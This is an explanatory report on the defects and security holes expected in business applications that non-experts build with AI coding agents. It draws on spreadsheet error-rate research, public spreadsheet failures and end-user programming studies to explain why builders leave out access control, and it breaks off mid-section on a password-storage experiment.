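# Overseeing business software that non-experts build with AI: expected defects, security holes and the reviews that catch them

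## What non-experts put into use, and which checks are missing

Vibe coding means describing an application in ordinary language, letting an AI system write the code, and accepting that code with little or no reading of it. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, trace the term to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who introduced it in February 2025. It spread quickly, and Collins Dictionary made it the word of the year for 2025. Its meaning also broadened, and many people now use it for any programming by conversation, including the work of professionals who check every line.

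Karpathy's narrower sense of "vibe coding" is the useful one for anyone who has to approve the result. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) distinguishes vibe coding from AI-assisted programming by who is responsible for what. In AI-assisted programming, a developer still designs the application, decides how to build it and reviews the code, while the AI supplies pieces. In vibe coding, the AI makes most of those decisions, including who may see what, and the person states goals and reacts to what appears on the screen. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026) still leaves the user responsible for validating what the tool produces, but a builder, meaning a person without software training who directs an AI to make an application, cannot do that by reading the code.

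Builders mostly work on an app-building platform, an online service such as Lovable or Replit that turns descriptions into an application and hosts it. The platform runs a coding agent, an AI system that plans, writes, runs and changes code over many steps. Jha and colleagues grade such systems from level 0 to level 5 by what the person still approves. At level 2 the person sees each set of code changes and accepts or rejects it. At level 3 the agent runs commands itself and the person approves the risky ones. At level 4 the person approves only the finished outcome, which may be an application already in use. At level 5 people set policies and the agent starts maintenance work on its own. The grade depends on how someone uses a tool, so the same agent can work at level 2 for an engineer and at level 4 for a colleague. The lower levels rarely apply to builders in practice, because approving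 code changes they cannot read amounts to working at level 4.

### From a request to a live application

For example, a sales assistant at a catering equipment supplier might get e-mails from customers all day about repairs and spare parts. She asks an app-building platform for a portal where they can log in, send a request and track its progress. She tries the result, asks for some changes, and a week later sends customers the link. Several things now exist that she never asked for by name.

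The front end is the pages, forms and buttons that run in the customer's browser, and it is the only part the customer sees. Because it runs on the customer's own machine, a customer with some technical skill can read and change its code, and so can bypass any rule that exists only there. The server, or back end, is a program that runs on the hosting company's computer. It receives what the browser sends, applies the firm's rules and sends back a response.

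The database stores information about customers and their requests. Builders rarely set one up from scratch. Supabase, which supplies ready-made back ends, offers a database with sign-up and login, server functions, file storage and automatic interfaces that let other programs reach the data. According to the research firm Sacra, Lovable has had its own back end since September 2025, which combines hosting, database, storage and login.

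A login establishes who a visitor is, while access control consists of the server-enforced rules that decide which data each user may see or change. A portal with a sound login but faulty access control can show every customer the requests of every other customer. One common form of access control is row-level security, in which the database itself applies the rules to each record. In the sample code on Supabase's front page, a few lines in the web page request the contents of a to-do table directly from the database without filtering by user, so the database's rules determine whether a visitor receives only his own items or everybody's.

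The portal also needs secrets, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that give a program access to another system. It needs one to send confirmation e-mails and another if it takes payments. Secrets belong on the server, because every visitor receives a copy of whatever is in the front end. Finally, the assistant presses a button to publish, and the platform assigns a public address where anyone on the internet can reach the portal.

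Her portal is a typical example. Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 open-source applications made with Lovable or with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and kept only those in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. Of these, 96% were web applications, and about 11% had a working public address. The median application had 8,254 lines of code (about 165 pages at 50 lines per page) in 100 files, and its first and last recorded changes were 8.4 days apart. The collection excludes very small and undocumented projects, so what builders typically make is probably shorter.

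### Defects, vulnerabilities and the OWASP Top 10

A defect is any fault that makes software do something other than what is needed. The portal has a defect if it shows Tuesday's repair visit under Wednesday, or loses requests from customers with an apostrophe in their name. A vulnerability is a defect that lets someone read, change or disrupt what they should not.

The OWASP Top 10 is the usual way to sort vulnerabilities. It lists the main classes of web application vulnerability and is published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit. Each class in the 2025 edition could turn up in the portal.

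| Class | What it could look like in the portal |
|---|---|
| Broken access control | A customer alters the request number in the web address and reads someone else's request |
| Security misconfiguration | Anyone can open the folder of uploaded photographs |
| Software supply chain failures | The portal relies on a ready-made code package with a known hole |
| Cryptographic failures | The database keeps passwords in readable form |
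| Injection | Someone types a command into the request form and the database executes it |
| Insecure design | To reset a password, a visitor answers a question whose answer is on the customer's website |
| Authentication failures | The login page accepts an unlimited number of password guesses |
| Software or data integrity failures | The portal installs updates without verifying where they come from |
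| Security logging and alerting failures | Nobody can find out afterwards who downloaded the customer list |
| Mishandling of exceptional conditions | When the login service breaks down, the portal lets everybody in |

Deng and colleagues audited 200 deployed applications and found at least one vulnerability in 91% of them. The most common type was broken access control, which they attributed to missing or incomplete permission checks.

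### When other people come to depend on it

Most of this would matter little if the assistant had made the portal for herself. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering*, a research survey by Ko, Abraham and colleagues that predates vibe coding by more than a decade, defines end-user programming as writing programs for one's own work and professional programming as writing code for others to use, regardless of skill. Spreadsheets are the most common example of end-user programming, but an experienced developer who writes a quick script to look at his own data is doing it too. An accountant can do both kinds, with one spreadsheet at home for a family loan and another at work that several colleagues use every year to prepare taxes.

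A program can therefore need more careful design and testing even when its code hasn't changed. Ko and colleagues argue that once a novice who has been designing web pages for herself designs one for somebody else, she has to plan for a wider range of uses, design and testing matter more, and there are more potential bugs. They treat this as a continuum, since no clear boundary separates a program for five people from one for fifty. The shift can also be unintended, as when a program turns out to be useful to others and code that was "untested, hacked together, and full of unexercised bugs" suddenly needs rigorous attention.

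The definition also fits AI-written software well because it doesn't depend on the language or the tool. It directs an approver to consider who relies on the application and what happens to them if it is wrong, rather than the builder's qualifications. An engineer's side project that customers have started to use therefore deserves the same questions as the assistant's portal. Software can now reach other people faster, though, because a hosted application can have a public address on its first day, whereas a spreadsheet usually reaches them when somebody sends the file.

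### The checks that drop out

A professional team whose customers rely on a program runs a series of checks on it, starting with requirements, an explicit statement of what the software must do and for whom. Ko and colleagues describe requirements in end-user work as implicit. People carry them in their heads, which works as long as the requirements are their own. The assistant knows better than any engineer what a repair request contains, but she is less likely to think of the customer's employee who changes jobs and should lose access. The survey mentions volunteers who built websites after Hurricane Katrina and did not validate data entry because they wanted to give users flexibility. As a result, the software carried errors over into a new database.

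In code review, another programmer reads each change before it is added to the product. Systematic reading of code or formulas by people to find errors is also called inspection. The portal gets no code review because its builder cannot do it and usually has no colleague whose job it is.

Testing is only partly missing when non-experts build software with AI. Professionals write small programs that feed the software known inputs and compare the output with the right answer, and a coding agent can write and run such tests too. But an agent that has misunderstood the task may well build the same misunderstanding into the tests, and a non-expert cannot read them to spot it. Non-experts who try the software themselves tend to follow the route they had in mind, logged in to their own account. Ko and colleagues describe professional testing as cautious and end-user testing as overconfident.

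Engineers also try out changes on a separate test copy of the application, filled with invented data, so that mistakes don't affect customers. A builder who has never heard of such a copy will experiment on the live portal and the live records unless the platform keeps the two apart. In an engineering team, someone other than the author approves each release, but the assistant presses the publish button herself. After release, a team monitors error reports and logs, with somebody on duty to react, while the assistant relies on complaints from customers.

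Complaints and her own clicking around will reveal the wrong repair date within days. They will reveal almost no access control problems, because a missing permission rule changes nothing on an honest user's screen.

Companies still require the full sequence of checks for software that their engineers own. In October 2026 Replit let staff outside engineering propose changes to that software. McLachlan (2026), in *Anyone can now bring their ideas into the company*, describes how a designer or support lead asks for a change to the company's core product. The agent makes the change, tests it in the running application and opens a pull request, a formal proposal to alter the code, which goes through a review that engineers control. The same announcement notes that almost anyone can build an app. A support lead who wants to fix a confusing setting in the main product therefore has to go through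 engineers, but can build a new portal full of customer records without any comparable check, unless the employer or the platform requires one. Some platforms have begun to add checks. Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) lists automatic security scans and publishing controls among the company's recent additions.

### How many people and applications

Most figures on how much non-experts build with AI come from the platforms themselves, and no outsider has audited them. Lovable reported in August 2026 that people had created more than 60 million projects since its launch in November 2024, and that the resulting applications drew over 900 million visits a month. Sacra put the total at more than 70 million projects by September, and The Next Web reported in June that people were starting roughly a million new ones a week. But these totals include every project anybody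 started, and Lovable's figures average about 15 visits per project per month. Web traffic is seldom even, so a large majority of these projects probably have almost no users.

According to Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026), which draws on usage data and a user survey, 80% of the people building on Lovable describe their role as non-technical, and nearly two-thirds come from outside the technology industry. Besides websites, they build customer databases, inventory systems and personnel platforms. Lovable says teams at Nursa, an American company with more than 200 employees, are building their own replacements for ten purchased software services.

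Employees at large companies use these tools whether or not their employers chose to adopt them. Lovable has users at nearly two-thirds of the Fortune 500, and *'Now you can have an agent navigate it'* (Constantin, 2026) reports from an appearance by co-founder Fabian Hedin that staff often found the tool on their own. Replit has more than 60 million users and a presence at 85% of the Fortune 500, according to *Replit eröffnet erste internationale Niederlassung in London*, a summary of its September 2026 press release. These percentages can exaggerate how widely the tools are used, since one employee with an account may be enough to count a company.

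The number of new databases is a better measure of working software, because an application that stores nothing seldom needs one. Supabase adds over one million databases a week, according to Copplestone (2026) in *Supabase is acquiring Turso*. In its funding announcement earlier in the year, the company attributed more than 60% of new databases to AI tools, and Knight (2026) reports in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* that AI agents created 60% of them in December. At that share, AI tools would create roughly 600,000 databases a week at this one supplier. Professional developers use AI tools too, so non-experts' share must be smaller, and nobody has published it.

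### Two questions for the approver

Whoever has to approve the assistant's portal, or to judge afterwards whether anyone checked it properly, needs to know how many faults to expect in an application of this kind before anybody has looked, and which checks find them. A quantity goes with each question. The base error rate is the long-run share of actions, such as formulas or lines written, that contain an error. The detection rate is the share of existing faults that a given check finds. If an application took *n* actions to make, with base error rate *e*, and goes through one check with detection rate *d*, then the expected number of faults left at release is

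*n* × *e* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose, for illustration, that one line in a hundred is wrong in an application of 8,254 lines. That is about 83 faults, and a check that finds half of them leaves about 41. A second check that also finds half would leave about 21, provided the two checks miss faults independently. If neither check detects missing permission rules, all of those rules will still be missing.

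## Estimating errors in advance from the spreadsheet record

The rate of one wrong line in a hundred was an illustration. Researchers have measured real rates since the 1980s, mostly in spreadsheets and in code written by professionals. Spreadsheets are the closest precedent for the assistant's portal, because the people who make them are usually not programmers and rarely test them, yet other people rely on the results. No comparably long record exists for applications that builders make with AI. An approver who wants an estimate before anyone has reviewed the application can start from the spreadsheet figures, as long as she knows how reliable they are and where the comparison may not hold.

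### How often people get a formula or a line wrong

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) puts base error rates at 1% to 5% for simple but nontrivial mental work such as writing, calculating and programming. Panko, a professor at the University of Hawaii, has collected error studies from many fields. His earlier paper *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) gives error rates of 0.2% to 0.5% for purely mechanical actions (typing or pointing at a cell) and 2% to 5% for a whole formula or line of code.

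| What people made | Share wrong |
|---|---|
| Lines of code, more than 6,000 inspections in industry | 1.9% |
| Lines of code, National Software Quality Experiment | 2.0% |
| Lines of code, 2,500 inspections at Cisco | 3.2% |
| Lines of code, 2.5 million lines over eight releases at AT&T | 3.7% |
| Spreadsheet cells, 14 laboratory studies with 967 people working alone | 3.9% |

In the laboratory studies, people worked on a written problem with a known answer, such as a two-year income forecast for a company selling microwave cookers, so the researchers could find every error. Most of the error rates are for work that its author considered finished. People make many more mistakes while typing and correct most of them immediately. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) cites three experiments in which people made mistakes in 11% to 21%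 of cells during entry.

Spreadsheets in daily use look little better than those from the laboratory. Panko combines the results of inspections of 85 working spreadsheets. The inspectors, mostly from commercial audit firms, spent several days on each spreadsheet and found errors in 94% of them. Those who also reported the share of faulty cells put it at 1.2%, 2.2% and 2.5%.

Older audits produced a much lower figure. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) lists seven audits that covered 367 spreadsheets and found errors in only 24% of them. But 273 of those spreadsheets were tax submissions to British customs officers, who counted an error only if it meant more tax was due. The share of spreadsheets found to be faulty therefore depends heavily on what the inspectors count and how hard they look.

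Programmers and spreadsheet authors make errors at similar rates, but programmers then remove most of theirs. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) reports that software companies spend 30% to 40% of their development effort on testing and inspection. This cuts the share of faulty lines from 2–5% to 0.1–0.2% by release. Working spreadsheets have almost as many errors as newly built ones because hardly anyone tests them thoroughly.

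### The chance of at least one error

Low rates per formula add up to a high chance that something in the whole is wrong. If *e* is the base error rate, a single formula is right with probability 1 − *e*. If errors occur independently, all *n* formulas are right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is what remains:

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* = 2% and *n* = 100, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. With an error rate of 1%, it is still 63%.

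| Formulas or lines | *e* = 0.1% | *e* = 1% | *e* = 2% | *e* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 87% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Most people greatly underestimate how likely a spreadsheet is to contain an error. According to Panko, many people who are told that 5% of formulas are wrong guess that a whole spreadsheet has a 15% or 20% chance of containing an error, which is roughly right only if it has three or four formulas.

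The calculation assumes that every formula is equally likely to be wrong and that one error doesn't make another more likely. It counts only original formulas, because a formula copied down a column was worked out only once. It doesn't distinguish errors that matter from those that don't.

Assuming that everybody makes errors at the same rate has a large effect on the estimated share of spreadsheets that contain one. Suppose half of all authors never make a mistake and the other half get 4% of their formulas wrong. The average is still 2%, but only 49% of spreadsheets with 100 formulas would contain an error, against 87% if everybody had the same rate. The expected number of errors per spreadsheet, *n* × *e*, is two in both cases, so it is the safer figure for an approver to use.

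It is also more informative for software. An application of 8,254 lines, the median in the collection by Deng and colleagues, is almost certain to contain an error at any of the error rates in the table. It would have an even chance of containing no errors at a rate of about one line in 12,000.

### The case that the figures are too high

Powell and colleagues at Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business reviewed the evidence for the 94% figure and found much of it weak. Three of the seven sources were unpublished, and most gave little or no information on what counted as an error or how the auditors had looked for errors. Thirty of the spreadsheets came from a single consultancy, Mercer, whose reviewers had raised "issues" with 6.9% of the formulas in the first version of each model. An issue is only a question for the model's author, and the models were revised six times on average before they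 were finished.

These thirty also make up over a third of the 85 spreadsheets in Panko's later total. Leaving them out changes little, because inspectors found errors in 50 of the remaining 55, or 91%. Two of the audit firms counted only large errors, so their figures may be too low. Panko's *Two Experiments in Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* also reports that an average of 5.2% of cells were wrong. The objection is much more serious for this average, which deserves little weight because Mercer supplied 30 of the 43 spreadsheets behind it.

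Powell and colleagues also warn against applying laboratory error rates to real work. A laboratory spreadsheet is small, and one person builds it in a short time. Hardly anyone uses it afterwards, so people have little chance to notice errors.

The same group ran its own audit in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2007), asking two consulting companies, a financial firm, a manufacturer and a college for five workbooks each. Each workbook's author first described it in a survey. Two researchers then audited it independently, using software to map its structure before examining every unique formula and most of the copied ones. They discussed each suspicious cell with the author, corrected the confirmed errors and measured how much the results changed.

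Reviewers raised 381 issues in 25 workbooks, of which 117 turned out to be errors. Some later summaries give 177 errors, repeating a misprint in the paper's text. Of the 117 errors, 70 changed a result. Nine workbooks had no errors, and in another five no error affected a result. Most of the effects that could be expressed as a percentage were under 10%, but four were over 100%. The largest error changed a figure by more than $110 million.

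Errors without effect often came from a formula that pointed to the wrong cell, which happened to hold the same value as the right one. Some spreadsheet authors knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but left it because the answer was correct. These errors are harmless only while the two values agree. People who approve software should be wary of the same reasoning, because an application keeps receiving new data.

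The errors were also very unevenly spread, with 66 of the 117 in two workbooks from the same organisation. If errors had occurred independently and at the same rate in every workbook, an average of 4.7 per workbook would have left about one workbook in a hundred clean, but more than a third were. Differences in size explain some of this, but differences in working practice clearly matter too. People did not take more care when more was at stake. A nearly perfect workbook scheduled nurses and doctors in a medical practice, where a mistake would be obvious and do little harm, while the error-prone ones included workbooks that calculated tax liabilities in the billions.

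One of the consulting companies had no errors in any of its five workbooks, which the researchers called "works of art". Croll (2008), in *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence*, calculated that if a quarter of all corporate spreadsheets are clean, the chance of five clean ones in a row is about 0.1%. He concluded that the company must have had a process for eliminating errors, though nobody has described one. The calculation is weaker evidence than it appears, because he did it after noticing the company's results and its staff had chosen which workbooks to submit. Croll also proposed inspecting five of an organisation's important spreadsheets, chosen at random, and treating the absence of consequential errors in all five as evidence that its controls work. This test is still useful, and a company that lets many employees build applications could use it on those applications.

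In an earlier audit, the Dartmouth group examined 50 workbooks and found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on the definition of an error. In reply, Aurigemma and Panko point out that the researchers spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each workbook, including the time to run the software and record the results. Commercial inspections take three to five people about 50 hours each. The researchers also had no contact with the people who built the workbooks, so they could not know what the workbooks were supposed to do. The researchers admit that they sometimes accepted a suspicious formula because they could not be sure it was wrong.

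This is a good reason to treat 0.8% to 1.8% as a minimum. It applies less to the audit of 25 workbooks, where the researchers had the authors' help. But that help introduces a different bias, because an author who has misunderstood the task will say that a faulty formula is correct.

The two sides disagree less about how often errors occur than their tone suggests, since rates of 1% and 4% both lead to several errors in a spreadsheet with a few hundred original formulas. They disagree more about how much the errors matter, and the Dartmouth group has better evidence on this because it corrected each error and recorded the effect.

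### Slips, logic errors and omissions

Panko divides the errors that produce wrong numbers into three kinds. A mechanical error, or slip, is a mistyped number or a reference to the wrong cell. In a logic error, the author chooses the wrong calculation or expresses the right one incorrectly. In an omission, the author leaves out something the model needs. The assistant could make all three in her portal. She might mistype the repair department's telephone number, she might have the portal count calendar days where the service contract specifies working days, and she might not have planned for a customer's employee who leaves his job but keeps his login.

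Slips are usually the smallest group. In one experiment that Panko reports, 45% of the errors were logic errors, 31% omissions and 23% slips. In another, 53% were omissions and 3% slips. That task asked for the cost of a wall built by crews of two working three eight-hour days, and participants kept forgetting to multiply by one of these numbers. They had the information in front of them but too much to keep in mind. Aurigemma and Panko found 97 errors in 44 spreadsheets that business students had built from a description, and 81 of those errors came from a wrong plan the student had made before entering anything in the cell.

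Omissions are the hardest errors to notice because a missing cost has no cell to check. A reviewer can find the omission only by comparing the spreadsheet with a complete list of what it should contain, and an author who forgot a cost while building the spreadsheet will probably forget it again while checking. Panko roughly estimates that inspectors find most slips, about half of the wrong formulas and almost none of the errors in a model's overall design, including omissions.

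AI reviewers also miss some errors. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) tested 20 AI models on a spreadsheet with 12 planted errors. The best model found all of them, but several others overlooked profit formulas that left out fixed costs.

The field audits don't show how common omissions are in practice. Powell and colleagues use "omission" for a formula that is wrong because an input cell is blank, which an auditor can see. They expected from the start to miss mistakes in how a spreadsheet's author had framed the problem, and said that these "may be the most consequential". The spreadsheets could therefore have many missing requirements despite the low counts.

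### What authors believe, and what experience improves

People who build spreadsheets are often overconfident in them. Panko (2008), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, asked 80 students to build the microwave cooker forecast, some alone and some in groups of three, and then to estimate the chance that they had made an error. Those who worked alone put the chance at 18% on average, but 86% of them had made an error. When he showed the results to a class and asked which of the solo workers thought their spreadsheets were correct, well over half raised their hands.

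The groups of three did much better than people working alone, with a cell error rate of 1.0% compared with 4.6%. Of the groups' spreadsheets, 27% contained errors, against an average estimate of 13%.

In a second experiment, Panko told some students beforehand that 80% of earlier participants had failed on a version of the forecast and 40% had failed on the wall. The warning made them less confident before they started, and 25% of them got both spreadsheets right, compared with 7% of the students who weren't warned. With 28 and 27 students in the two groups, that is about seven students against two, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Both groups became more confident while they worked, and the average estimate of the chance of an error fell from 49% to 38%, apparently because finding and fixing a few mistakes persuades people that they have found them all.

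The same students put the chance of an error in a single cell at 12.5%, which is far too high. At that rate, a model of 42 cells would have a 99.6% chance of containing an error, well above what they expected for the whole spreadsheet. They still underestimated the risk for the whole, as one would expect of people who don't compound the risk across cells. Appearance also misleads people. In an experiment by Reithel and colleagues, people trusted a long, well-formatted spreadsheet more than a short one, although a longer spreadsheet has more places for an error.

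Experience helps less than most managers assume. On the wall task, Panko reports cell error rates of 2.2% for undergraduates, 2.1% for business students with little spreadsheet practice and 1.1% for business students with at least 250 hours of it. The differences were not statistically significant, but with only 17 experienced students, the comparison could easily have missed a real halving. Panko also cites a handbook on human error by Swain and Guttman, which similarly reports that novices make at most about twice as many errors as people with more than six months' practice, and that further practice brings little improvement. Halving the error rate is worthwhile, but going from 2% to 1% only lowers the chance of at least one error in 100 formulas from 87% to 63%.

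Experience makes people faster at building and checking, but practised inspectors found no more errors than beginners. It improves people's judgment of their own accuracy only when they learn how their work turned out. Panko contrasts expert bridge players, who see the result of every hand and judge their chances well, with blackjack dealers, who have no reason to analyse results and judge no better than anyone else. The assistant is more like the dealers when customers don't report faults.

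### What 121 public failures had in common

Error rates don't show which errors do serious damage. In *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, Thorne and Collins (2026) analysed 121 incidents between 1995 and 2026 from an archive kept by the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group (EuSpRIG). They used ChatGPT to propose groupings, then checked and reassigned the cases by hand. The archive can show how spreadsheets fail but not how often, because it contains only failures that somebody traced to a spreadsheet and reported publicly.

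Ordinary slips and mistakes account for 71 of the 121 cases: 35 formula errors, 19 data-entry errors and 17 errors in copying, sorting or moving data. In 1995 an accountant at Fidelity's Magellan fund left out a minus sign, which turned a loss of $1.3 billion into a gain, and the fund had to withdraw a dividend it had announced. In 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund reported that a wrong date in the calculation of its benchmark had cost it about $92 million. Both organisations had plenty of skilled staff, but neither had a check on the cell containing the error.

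Another 32 cases, more than a quarter, involved no wrong numbers. In 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom-of-information request with a spreadsheet in which one tab listed the name, rank and location of all 10,799 officers and civilian staff. Hidden rows in a Ministry of Defence file exposed about 18,700 Afghan applicants, and the British government set up a secret resettlement programme for those in danger. A reviewer who recalculated every formula in these files would have found nothing wrong. These leaks are the closest spreadsheet equivalent of a portal that shows one customer another's data.

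Hidden or embedded data is also the category with the clearest rise, with eight of its twelve cases since 2020. Regulators and journalists may have become more interested in data breaches, so incidents may not have risen as much as reports.

The amount of harm depended on what decision relied on the spreadsheet and whether anyone checked the result before acting on it, and had little to do with the kind of error. Thorne and Collins compare Conviviality, a British drinks company where a £5.2 million arithmetic mistake contributed to its collapse, with Snyder County, Pennsylvania, where a similar mistake led to the discovery of about $330,000 in unexpected revenue. A mistake in a ventilation spreadsheet for a children's hospital in Edinburgh went unnoticed for eight years and led to £16 million of remedial work. In the Putney count at the 2024 British general election, the announced total omitted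 6,558 votes because of a spreadsheet fault.

Errors can also appear when people leave. Staff who prepared the Hobart Cup, an Australian horse race, knew that the spreadsheet of starting positions needed an unwritten correction. After they left, nobody made the correction, and the 2026 race was about 37 metres too short.

Thorne and Collins recommend matching scrutiny to the importance of the decision, whatever the size of the file. For whoever approves the portal, this means asking what data it holds and what customers and staff will do based on what it shows, before asking how complicated it is.

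### Predictions for applications built with AI

The spreadsheet record leads to five predictions about an unchecked application like the portal, though each could turn out to be wrong.

An application of typical size will contain many defects. At rates of 1% to 4%, 8,254 lines would contain between about 80 and 330. Even at the 0.1% to 0.2% that professional software reaches after extensive testing, there would be 8 to 17. The main reason to doubt these estimates is that they use human error rates. AI systems seldom mistype, and a coding agent can run and repair its code before the builder sees anything, so the rate per line may be much lower. Errors in fitting the parts together may replace slips. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tested eight AI models on realistic business tasks involving whole workbooks. The models did moderately well at changing single cells, but the best, Claude Opus 4.6,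 got only 35% of the tasks right. Stronger models have since replaced it.

Going by the Dartmouth workbooks, some applications will be nearly clean and others full of faults. This prediction may fail because those workbooks had many different authors, whereas a few AI models write most of the new applications and repeat the same errors. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) found that a model's insecure coding patterns recurred across types of application, often enough for an outsider to predict hidden vulnerabilities from the visible features. Different models share weaknesses too, and *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) names their training data as the most plausible cause. If errors recur in this way, they are not independent, and the compounding formula gives the wrong chance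 of a clean application even when the average rate is right. An approver who finds one missing permission rule should therefore look for the same gap everywhere else the AI wrote similar code.

Most of the defects that remain after the builder's own testing will be omissions and misunderstandings. AI-built software might have fewer omissions than a spreadsheet, which contains only what its author puts in, because the AI has learned from many existing applications and may add a common feature that the builder never mentioned.

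An approver can learn very little from the builder's confidence, which a polished-looking application will raise without good reason. Having built several applications won't make that confidence much more reliable unless someone has shown the builder the faults in them. However, none of the overconfidence experiments used anything written by AI, and people may be more suspicious of code that a machine wrote than of formulas they worked out themselves.

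Many defects will do no harm, and the damage from the rest will depend on what the application is used to decide and whose data it holds. Some of the worst failures will involve no wrong figure on any screen. This prediction is weakest where it assumes that harmless defects stay harmless. A wrong formula in an unimportant part of a workbook usually does no harm, but strangers can reach an application with a public address, and some will look for defects to exploit.

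## Why builders leave out security they never knew to ask for

A missing access rule is an omission, the kind of error that reviewers of spreadsheets almost never find. The sales assistant who made the repair portal left the rule out without ever considering it. Research on end-user programming explains how this happens, and experiments show that it happens to trained programmers too.

### Requirements that turn up along the way

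The requirements in end-user programmers' heads are often incomplete at first. According to Ko and colleagues, they become clear only as the program takes shape. The assistant sees the request form, notices that it has no field for a serial number and asks for one. Then she notices that she can't sort the requests by date. Professional teams' requirements change too, but the teams expect it and have procedures for it.

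Working this way is quick and suits a program that only its author uses, but nearly every requirement starts with something the builder noticed on the screen. A rule such as "one customer must not be able to read another's requests" is easy to miss because it describes something that should never happen and protects people who aren't there when the software is built. The assistant would accept the rule at once if anyone mentioned it.

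Checking also competes with her real job. Ko and colleagues describe Alan Blackwell's attention investment model, in which a person weighs the perceived benefits, expected pay-off, perceived cost and perceived risks of an action before giving it attention. If she spends an afternoon looking for security holes in the portal, customer e-mails go unanswered, and her only gain is that something bad doesn't happen later. On this model, people skip careful analysis because it seems to take more attention than it is worth, not because they are lazy. That is reasonable when the person who made the program bears the loss if it fails. But if the portal fails, customers bear much of the loss, and they have no say in whether she checks it.

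### Why trying the application cannot reveal a missing rule

Every test needs an oracle, a person or document that determines whether a result is right. End-user programmers are usually their own oracle. In the spreadsheet studies that Ko and colleagues cite, 5% to 23% of users' judgments about values were wrong, and users accepted wrong values much more often than they rejected right ones. Showing people results immediately, without indicating whether the results were correct, made them more overconfident. App-building platforms do much the same when they display the running application after each request.

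A missing access rule is harder to catch than a wrong value, because normal use shows the oracle nothing wrong. Suppose the server in one version of the portal checks that a repair request belongs to the customer asking for it, while the server in another returns any request the browser asks for. The assistant logs in as a test customer, opens the list and clicks on a request. The page asks only for that customer's requests, so both versions display the same thing. They differ only when someone asks for a record the page didn't offer, for instance by changing the number in the web address.

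Her check therefore cannot catch this fault, however careful she is. Using the portal from her own staff account won't reveal it either, because she is supposed to see everything there.

Debugging may even make access control weaker over time. Ko and colleagues describe debugging as starting with a question about why a program misbehaves, and they report that end-user programmers often change things until the program appears to work, which can introduce new errors. If a rule is too strict, a customer who can't open his own request complains, and the assistant tells the AI to fix it, which it can do by loosening the rule. Nobody complains when a rule is too loose, so if each reported problem ends in a slightly looser rule, the portal gets closer to letting everybody in.

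### What informal web developers tested

People without programming training were building websites with logins and databases twenty years before vibe coding. In *"Designing for the Web" Revisited*, Rosson, Ballin and colleagues (2005) surveyed 334 web developers recruited through software user groups, computer clubs and similar organisations, deliberately seeking out casual developers alongside professionals. Whether respondents called themselves programmers seldom helped predict their answers.

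These people valued security features and took care over their work. When asked to rate ten features from 1 to 5, they rated access restrictions highest, at 4.08, ahead of online databases and member registration. They also agreed strongly that they spent a lot of time getting a site's layout, content and interactive elements right before it went live.

Rosson and colleagues then asked respondents to describe in their own words how and when they tested. Most of the 415 comments about methods concerned browsers and operating systems, and many people said they mainly "eyeball" the site before launch. Only one respondent mentioned testing security. The question followed others about usability and browser compatibility, which probably steered the answers, so more respondents may have tested security than mentioned it. The result is still striking because the group had rated access restrictions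 above everything else.

Rosson and colleagues noted that access restrictions were easy to imagine but hard to build with the tools of the time. Some informal developers must therefore have gone without a members' area. With AI, a builder who could never have programmed a login now gets one in minutes, but she still has to know to test it as somebody who shouldn't get in.

The same problem appears in automation services. IFTTT (short for "if this, then that") lets people connect devices and online services with simple rules, called recipes at the time, that each join a trigger to an action. In *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite*, Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues (2017) examined 19,323 different recipes that users had published. They labelled each trigger and action by who could find out about the event and who could cause it. They classed a recipe as potentially unsafe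 if it passed information to a wider audience or let a less trusted source control something more trusted.

About half the recipes were potentially unsafe. In a talk on the results, *Security & Privacy Flaws in End-User IoT Programming*, the researchers classified 17% of all recipes as leaks, 23% as untrusted control and 10% as both. One recipe posted every new phone photograph publicly on Flickr, which could be useful on a road trip but would also publish a photograph of the user's passport. Another copied every e-mail attachment to a cloud folder, and so could spread a malicious file to all the user's devices. Both recipes work as described, so trying them out would not reveal these problems.

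The figure of one half is an upper estimate and a poor guide to actual harm. For example, the researchers had to assume that a cloud folder was shared when it might be private, and people who post their step count on Twitter probably mean to. *How Risky are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* examined 732 rules that 28 people had actually installed and found that far fewer posed a realistic risk to those people. The participants were mostly unconcerned, even after the researchers explained the possible harms. But many of the rules monitored incidental users, who had not chosen them. A builder's lack of worry is likewise poor evidence that an application holding other people's data is safe.

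### Trained programmers leave it out too

Programmers would add the missing security without prompting if lack of training were the only reason builders leave it out. Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* with 20 computer science students in Bonn. Each had up to eight hours to write the registration step for a university social network, which involved storing users' passwords. The researchers told half the students to store the passwords securely, and told the other half that the study was about how easy certain programming frameworks were to use.

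The well-known way to store passwords securely is to keep a hash of each one, which is the result of a one-way calculation, instead of the password itself. A thief who copies the database then can't read the passwords. Before hashing, the program adds a different random text, called a salt, to each password so that identical passwords produce different hashes. The calculation should also be deliberately slow, to hinder a thief who guesses passwords and compares the results. The researchers awarded up to seven points for these features and treated a score of six as good practice.

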